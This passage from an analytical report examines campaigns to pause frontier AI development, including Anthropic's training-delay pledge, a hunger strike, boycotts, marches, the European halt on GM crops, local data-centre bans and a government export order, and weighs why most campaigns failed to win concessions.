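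Even 84 days may overstate the delay, because the pledge covers only the newest model and Anthropic's researchers can presumably keep using the previous one during the wait. Amodei called the pledge a "first small step" and an experiment.

Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Parekh, citing Reuters, noted that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, to $98.85. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have liked the idea of a law that would slow competitors. But if they had expected Anthropic to lose its lead because of the delay, the price should have fallen.

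The announcement came a week after a hunger strike began outside Anthropic's offices and eleven days after the arrests there. Neither is likely to have caused it. The training delay had already started in November, and the company had told investors on the 10th that it was considering what meeting its own threshold implied. The joint statement of 18 November is slightly more likely to have caused it, since prominent people criticised Anthropic for exactly this work just before its share sale. But Amodei had been arguing for a slowdown since September and would have had to follow up at some point.

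### Elliot Callender's hunger strike

Elliot Callender, 22, began posting daily updates from outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on 23 November. He wants the company to stop work on recursive self-improvement. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) reported that he had listed eight conditions, any one of which would end his hunger strike. He said he could go without food for 40 days or more. A second protester, Sky Parker, joined him for a planned four-day fast, and several people sat with him at a table of empty plates on Thanksgiving.

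Four of the conditions concern AI policy:

- Anthropic puts a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products.
- Anthropic halts AI research and training, and spends at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty.
- Governments ratify a treaty that halts AI development.
- California or the federal government uses executive powers to halt self-improving AI.

The other four are reasons he might stop anyway, such as his health falling below limits he has set or finding a better use of his time.

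The list is better designed than Guido Reichstadter's demands of 2025 because it includes something Anthropic could do without giving up its business. Adding a warning label would take a few engineers a few days. By contrast, Anthropic held about $131 billion around the time it filed its prospectus, so 80% of its cash would come to about $105 billion, before counting revenue or the proceeds of the share sale. If it stopped developing AI, it could not keep its commitments to cloud providers.

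TechSpot pointed out that Anthropic has already told investors that AI could end humanity. But a risk warning in a prospectus helps protect the company from shareholder lawsuits, while the same warning above a chat window might lead nervous customers to switch to a rival that doesn't display one. If Anthropic agrees, Callender plans to take the demand to OpenAI next, and success there would reduce that disadvantage.

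The company did not immediately respond when Davis asked for comment. On 2 December Callender was on the tenth day of his hunger strike, according to Pho's *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (2026). Amodei's new pledges had not ended the strike. They met none of the eight conditions, and the 14-day wait restricts self-improving AI without stopping it.

### Should the movement break the law?

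Pho described a gap between how urgent the danger seems to AI safety advocates and how willing they are to take drastic measures. Someone who believes AI may kill everyone within a few years can look insincere holding a banner at a permitted weekend protest. Stop AI's founders drew that conclusion in 2024 and began their blockades.

But however bad a disaster would be, a sit-in may not make it less likely. Office blockades have done developers almost no harm, and courts have become quicker to punish people who return. PauseAI's lawful approach lets it work with members of parliament, who might not want to be associated with people on trial. The union leaders behind Irreplaceable may have similar concerns, although unions have their own long history of illegal strikes and sit-ins.

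On the other hand, drastic action gets far more attention per participant. About 30 students in a lobby made national news in August, and several technology publications have covered Callender, who acts largely alone. That matters for a movement that rarely draws large crowds, though the attention hasn't yet led to concessions. A hunger strike is also a compromise between the two camps, since it is drastic but usually legal, and the person at risk has chosen the risk.

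Two episodes of alleged violence made this argument harder to make. In November 2025 Stop AI expelled its co-founder Sam Kirchner, who had allegedly assaulted its leader and renounced nonviolence. The group warned the police because it feared he might get a weapon and use it against AI company employees. In April 2026 a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. PauseAI and Stop AI condemned the attack.

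Neither episode was civil disobedience, but a security guard who has read about both may not distinguish a protester with a chain from an attacker with a bottle of petrol. Companies now have a good reason to keep all protesters at a distance. That could do the most harm to peaceful campaigners' efforts to talk to employees, which have had the best chance of success.

There is little sign that the attack reduced support. The July march in San Francisco drew about twice as many people as the one in March, and Irreplaceable's founders launched their group four months after the attack. The October protest drew only two dozen people, but it fell on a Tuesday and competed with events in dozens of other cities. Turnout can't show whether some employees or officials stopped answering campaigners' emails after April.

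## Which explanations fit all the cases

Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, compared 43 publicised disputes over AI. The challengers had won nothing, or only a gesture, in just six of them. Two of those six, the March 2023 pause letter and the 2025 hunger strike outside Anthropic, were campaigns against frontier AI developers.

### Forty-three disputes over AI

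The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI going wrong, for words like "protest", "petition" and "lawsuit". They added cases from two earlier academic collections and the press, which gave them 87 candidates. They kept a case if identifiable people had acted to press a specific demand on an identifiable organisation, and stopped adding cases once new ones no longer changed their categories.

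That rule excluded manifestos and scholarly critiques. It would probably have excluded the January 2024 criticism of OpenAI too, since the critics were mostly answering a reporter's questions. The ChatGPT boycott probably gained support too late to be included.

One researcher coded all 43 cases, recording who complained, about what, how the organisation responded and what came of it. Two colleagues each checked half. They disagreed about 12 cases, mostly because the first coder had missed some evidence, and settled these by finding more and talking it over. From the timelines they picked out five factors that kept affecting whether a challenge gained or lost momentum:

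- how clearly people could show a harm and trace it to someone
- how broad and visible the coalition was
- what giving in would cost the organisation, and whether it had an alternative to the disputed system
- whether a court or regulator could force it to comply
- how the challengers framed the problem

Two of the cases show how much enforcement matters. Authors sued Anthropic over pirated books, and European regulators fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, for misusing people's data. Both complaints were well documented and had active supporters. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay at least $1.5 billion and destroy the datasets containing pirated books. Clearview has avoided paying most of its €95.7 million in fines by arguing that it has no presence in Europe and is therefore outside the regulators' jurisdiction.

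Some of the quickest wins were possible because the target had an alternative ready. In August 2020 an algorithm lowered nearly 40% of British A-level results, the grades that decide university places. The government gave in within days, and could do so because it already had teachers' assessments to use instead. An AI developer that agrees to pause has no comparable alternative. It can keep selling its current model, but only until a rival releases a better one.

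Pi and colleagues put the pause letter in their lowest category, "minimal or unresolved", because the harm was still a prediction, the demand was broad, and a pause would have gone against the commercial direction of the whole industry.

The breadth of the demand is the least convincing of these explanations. The Future of Life Institute asked a few companies to stop one activity for six months, a more specific demand than some that succeeded. The institute was vague about how the pause would end and attached a long list of policies, but neither Sam Altman nor Sundar Pichai gave the length of the list as a reason for refusing. The commercial explanation is much stronger, because these companies exist to train better models.

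The rating fairly describes the letter's direct effect. But the researchers recorded the case as over within the year, so the rating leaves out any later influence on the final text of the EU's AI Act. Their summary credits the letter with prompting discussion of regulation and safety audits throughout 2023.

### What the sample can't show

The organisation dropped the disputed system or project in 16 of the 43 cases, but that share is not a reliable success rate. The researchers relied on public sources, so they missed campaigns that no journalist covered and companies that quietly dropped a plan after a few complaints. The academic collections they drew on also covered organisations' decisions to discontinue algorithms, which probably tilted the sample towards success.

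The researchers also derived the five factors from the same cases they are supposed to explain, and have not yet tested them on new ones. Most of the disputes were with government agencies, employers or companies that don't train frontier models. A school district that gives up a formula for grading its teachers loses much less than OpenAI would by giving up its next model.

The sample can still rule out explanations, because one clear exception shows that a condition doesn't always defeat a campaign.

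Objections to predicted harm have sometimes succeeded. In 2019 a coalition of 26 organisations in the San Francisco area persuaded the city's board of supervisors to vote eight to one to ban city departments from using facial recognition, before its use became widespread. In August 2021 Apple announced that it would scan photos on people's phones for images of child abuse. It paused the plan a month later because of privacy objections, and eventually cancelled it, although the feature had never run and nobody could point to a victim.

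These campaigners had other advantages. In San Francisco they were appealing to the body that could impose the ban, and Apple only had to give up a feature that brought in no money of its own. The organisers of the pause letter had no body to appeal to that could impose a pause, and they were asking for something far more expensive.

Pi and colleagues also argue that strength in one factor can't make up for weakness in another. A strong coalition, for example, can't replace enforceable law. Project Maven, a case in their own sample, is an exception. Google dropped that Pentagon contract in 2018, although no law required it to, because it could not easily do without the employees who objected.

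Google's staff have not had the same success against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract that Google and Amazon signed with the Israeli government in 2021. Hundreds of workers have signed letters or joined demonstrations against it. The staff had a similar complaint both times, but giving in was much harder the second time because Google could let the Maven contract expire, whereas the Nimbus contract prevents it from withdrawing its services.

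### Boycotts

Brayden King, a management researcher at Northwestern University, studies how companies respond to activists. In *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (2011), he used American boycotts from 1990 to 2005 to separate two kinds of damage. A boycott can hurt a company's business, which he measured by the fall in its share price, and its image, which he measured by how often the national press covered the boycott.

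Public demonstrations, celebrity support and a formal organisation behind the boycott brought more coverage, but none affected the share price. The price depended more on which company the activists had targeted. Large companies were more vulnerable, and companies with spare resources were less so. Coverage and price falls also reinforced each other, since continuing coverage led to further falls.

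King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, looked at which companies gave in to boycotts. Press attention was the main influence, and it had more effect on companies whose reputation had recently declined. In the studies King reviewed, at least a quarter of prominent boycotts won some concession. In 2001, for example, Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition boycotted Toyota over an advertisement that he said reinforced racial stereotypes. Toyota withdrew the advertisement and announced plans to spend 35% more with minority businesses.

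OpenAI's behaviour in March 2026 fits this research fairly well. The press covered the boycott heavily, OpenAI's reputation was already suffering, and the company made a partial concession. The share-price results are harder to apply, because OpenAI's shares did not trade publicly. Anthropic's shares now do, but it has well over $100 billion in the bank, and King found such companies hard to hurt financially.

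His boycotts also addressed different complaints from the AI campaigns. The most common were religious (23%) or about racial discrimination (13%). A company can usually settle such a complaint by withdrawing an advertisement or changing how it treats people. No frontier developer could satisfy a demand to stop training with changes like these. So the rate of one in four, which already covers only prominent boycotts, is probably too optimistic for the pause groups.

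King has since become less sure that boycotts still work. He told the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research that companies might do better to "wait it out", because activists now announce so many boycotts that the public can't follow any of them for long. OpenAI did roughly this with QuitGPT after its concession in March.

American companies that faced boycotts also went on to give less money to politicians, and politicians returned a larger share of the companies' donations. This should encourage QuitGPT a little, but its complaint was about a gift from OpenAI's president and his wife, and a company has less control over its executives' own money than over its own donations.

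### Marches

The effect of a march is hard to measure because people tend to march where many others already agree with them, so a county that later votes the marchers' way might have done so anyway. *Do protests work?*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes only studies that account for this problem. The reviewer disclosed a 2024 donation to PauseAI US.

Most of these studies compare counties where it rained on the day of a national protest with counties where it stayed dry, because unexpected rain keeps some protesters at home for reasons unrelated to politics. If the dry counties later move further towards the protesters' side, the larger turnout probably caused the difference.

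Researchers can check the method by repeating the calculation with rain on other days, which should predict nothing. The studies of the first Earth Day in 1970 and the Tea Party protests of 2009 largely passed this check. A study of the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020 failed it because rain in six of nine other periods also seemed to matter. The reviewer therefore left that study out of the main calculation.

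Combining the Tea Party, Earth Day and the 2017 Women's March, the reviewer estimated that protests moved votes by 1.59 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.48. (For Earth Day, a survey of environmental attitudes stood in for votes.) The usual 95% range is therefore:

1.59 ± 1.96 × 0.48 = 0.65 to 2.53 points

Researchers are less likely to publish studies that find no effect. To allow for this, the reviewer added one imaginary study showing no effect for each real study. The estimate fell to 0.80 points with a standard error of 0.41, which gives a range from about zero to 1.6 points.

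The reviewer was 90% confident that protests work in some settings, but was unsure how far the results generalise. The protests studied were all large, nationwide and American, and the studies measured votes and attitudes, not what a company did. The Tea Party study found about 12.6 extra votes per protester. At that rate, the 400 people who marched past the AI companies' offices in San Francisco in July 2026 would have produced about 5,000 votes, which would help only if candidates were competing over a pause.

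*Do protests matter?* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, gives a more pessimistic answer, "only rarely". It cites a study of 14 American movements from 2017 to 2022 that compared online interest, policy views and voting intentions before and after each one began. Such a comparison could easily miss a shift of one or two points, so the two sets of results may conflict less than they seem to. Either way, a march is a slow and uncertain way to influence a company.

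Violence can hurt a campaign's cause. A study in the same review used rainfall to estimate the effect of violent protests in the 1960s, and found that they lowered support for the Democrats among white voters by about 5.6 points. PauseAI and Stop AI therefore had a practical reason, as well as a moral one, to condemn the alleged attack on Altman's home.

### Genetically modified crops

The European halt on new genetically modified crops is probably the nearest thing to a successful pause. Opposition grew quickly after 1996, when the first of the crops arrived and mad cow disease had already frightened people about food. In Britain it rose from 33% to 51% in three years. The supermarket chain Iceland dropped modified ingredients in March 1998, and the other big chains followed within about a year. Several governments banned crops that the European Union had already approved. In June 1999 five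 of them refused to approve any more, which stopped new approvals for years.

The campaigners do not seem to have needed huge crowds. Small groups got a lot of coverage with stunts, such as occupying the seed company Monsanto's offices in superhero costumes, so low turnout does not necessarily mean the AI protests will fail.

One researcher, who had also taken part in AI protests, estimated that the protests raised the chance of a halt by 30 to 50 percentage points. This is a judgement based on reading the history, and no experiment or statistical comparison supports it.

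The campaign had advantages that AI protesters lack. Supermarkets could switch back to ordinary ingredients at little cost, and shoppers had seen few benefits from the modified ones. But hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, often for free, and many would miss them. The campaigners also had allies in power, including Green parties in some governments, and those governments could block an approval themselves.

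Some activists destroyed trial fields, which made research more expensive. One British wheat trial needed an extra £180,000 of security, which would be negligible for a company that spends billions on data centres.

Even this victory did not stop the technology. By 2018 European farmers grew less than 100,000 hectares of modified crops a year, while American farmers grew more than 70 million. This was a good result for Europeans who wanted the crops kept out of local fields, but a similar outcome for AI would not be enough for someone who fears superintelligence, because a dangerous system trained in the United States could still harm people in a country that had banned it.

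### Seven explanations compared

In the table below, "fits" means that the condition was present and probably helped the company refuse. The judgements for the 2024 criticism and the 2026 boycott are rougher than the others because neither is among Pi and colleagues' cases.

| Explanation | 2023 letter | Street protests | 2024 criticism | 2026 boycott |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand too large | Fits | Partly: Google also refused modest demands | Partly: OpenAI would have lost one kind of customer | Partly: OpenAI changed the terms but kept the contract |
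| Harm not yet visible | Fits | Mostly fits | Fits | Partly: surveillance was a fear, but the donations were real |
| No enforcer | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Competition | Fits | Fits where protesters wanted a halt | Weak: rivals still limited military work | Mixed: one rival attracted users, others could have taken the contract |
| Too few participants | Doesn't fit | Fits | Fits | Doesn't fit |
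| No customer exit | Fits | Fits | Fits | Doesn't fit |
| Poor tactics | Partly: no clear end and no inspectors | Partly: some blockades hit closed offices | Partly: the critics learned too late | Weak: the target was clear and quitting was easy |

A campaign's success depends far more on whether the company needs the people objecting than on how many there are. More than 30,000 people signed the pause letter and millions took some part in the boycott, while about 4,000 employees were enough to end Google's work on Maven.

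Competition is executives' favorite explanation, and it accounts well for the failure of the call for a pause. It doesn't explain why OpenAI dropped its ban on military use in January 2024. OpenAI did this before Anthropic, Meta and Google loosened their own rules, so it was seeking a new customer rather than catching up with rivals who already had the business. Competition also doesn't rule out small sacrifices. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks.

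The size of a demand matters only relative to the threat behind it. Google gave up a Pentagon contract in 2018, but in 2025 it refused to publish a timetable for safety reports. The timetable was probably the smaller request, but the people asking for it had much less to threaten Google with.

Poor tactics are the hardest explanation to judge, since nobody knows how the same campaign would have done with better ones. Chaining an office's doors on a Saturday was a weak way to disrupt it. But QuitGPT avoided most of the usual mistakes and still got only part of what it wanted, so better tactics alone would probably not have won a pause.

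The lack of an enforcer is the only explanation that fits all four campaigns. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because there was also no enforcer in the Maven dispute or when OpenAI tightened its Pentagon contract in March 2026. In both cases, the company made concessions because people it needed were objecting.

That points back to leverage, but this explanation can easily become circular when the only evidence that a campaign lacked leverage is that it lost. A fair test has to examine the situation before the outcome by asking who could withhold something the company needed, whether they had threatened to do so, and how long the company could manage without it.

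By that test, the pause letter, the street protests and the January 2024 criticism were all weak. OpenAI's unhappy users and employees were stronger in March 2026, and Google's staff were strongest in 2018. The results rank in roughly the same order, as the theory predicts, but anyone ranking the campaigns already knows how they turned out, and there are very few cases.

The union vote at Google DeepMind's London office may be a better test, because nobody knows the result yet. Suppose the staff win a right to refuse military projects, and many use it. Leverage will look like a good explanation if Google then drops some of those projects. If Google just moves the work to other offices, the employees had less leverage than that explanation requires.

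### Towns that can refuse a data centre

In 2026 many American voters stopped companies from building data centres. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) cites a count by Ballotpedia, which tracks American elections. By 4 November, voters had decided 47 local measures on data centres that year, and they chose tighter control in 46 of them. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that CNBC counted 41 measures, in ten states, on the 3 November ballot alone.

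The voters opposed data centers for reasons other than slowing down AI research. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, describes anger over utility costs and pollution. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, also describes a wish for local control.

Residents who oppose data centres get their power from planning law. A data centre needs suitably zoned land and a building permit, and the council of Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5–0 on 9 November to keep refusing applications for either until 30 June 2027. The council could do this without persuading companies, embarrassing them or taking away their customers. Edmond's residents therefore needed only their own council to act, while the pause letter could work only if every leading developer agreed to it.

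The residents' success is further evidence against the idea that campaigns against predicted harms are bound to fail. In 2024 residents of Peculiar, Missouri, opposed a $1.5 billion data centre before it was built, when any harm from it was still a prediction. A woman from Indiana who had defeated a similar project helped them and shared her campaign materials. The town's board removed data centres from its list of permitted land uses, which ended the plan. However, noise and electricity bills are easy to imagine, and people can visit a town that already has a data centre, whereas superintelligence does not exist yet.

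The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require independent reviews and public hearings for large projects, by 325 to 105. The mayor objected to treating the result as a verdict on data centres, and the proposal would not have affected the data centre a developer was already building there, according to *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026).

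The resident who led Harwood's campaign told Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*, that people learned of the project about three weeks before construction began. The mayor had signed a non-disclosure agreement with the developer two months earlier. A town can only use its veto if it hears of a plan in time. OpenAI's critics had the same problem in January 2024.

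A local veto is also easy to get round. Suppose nine towns out of ten would refuse a data centre, and a company approaches 20 towns that decide independently of each other. The chance that at least one accepts is:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

The true chance may be lower, since towns copy each other and not every town has enough electricity. But the company can keep looking, and it mainly loses time by doing so. If enough towns refuse, the delays could slow the training of new models. No such slowdown is visible so far, and any slowdown would be a side effect of a campaign about something else.

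The companies have at least had to respond. Levy (2026), in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*, reported in August that local opposition was already disrupting the plans of some of the world's richest companies. Rogelberg describes OpenAI and others rebranding their building programmes and promising benefits to the places that accept them. This opposition has affected a frontier developer directly, and more than most of the street protests did, but it has changed how OpenAI deals with towns, not what it trains.

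President Trump has defended the industry, according to Levy. Towns get their planning powers from their states, and a state or federal law could take some of those powers away.

### The order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

A US government order of 12 June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models within a few hours, something no campaign has achieved.

The government used its power over exports. American law lets officials restrict who receives sensitive technology, including foreigners already in the country, and people who deliberately break the rules can go to prison. Protesters could not threaten Anthropic's managers with anything similar.

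Obeying was expensive too. Anthropic was earning about $90 million a day in the first half of the year. If the order cost it a tenth of that for two weeks, which is an invented share, it lost:

0.1 × $90 million × 14 = $126 million

That is about a thousand times the $120,000 a three-hour office blockade might cost a company. Anthropic still complied, presumably because defying the order would have been far worse.

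The episode shows that a developer can withdraw its best models within hours and recover, which is some evidence against the view that a pause is technically impossible. But it was not a victory for the pause movement, because the order only restricted who could use two finished models, and Anthropic could keep training its next one.

The government was also acting on its own worry about jailbreaks, and there is no sign that a march or an open letter prompted it to act. Three years of warnings may have made officials more willing to believe that AI could be dangerous, but a reported weakness in a powerful model would probably have worried them anyway. Campaigners had no say in what Anthropic promised before the models came back.

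The voters who blocked data centres had the power to do so themselves, at least within their own towns. Campaigners who want to use the federal government's power have to persuade officials who may want the opposite. In February the government punished Anthropic for being too careful about military work, though in June it forced the company to be more careful.
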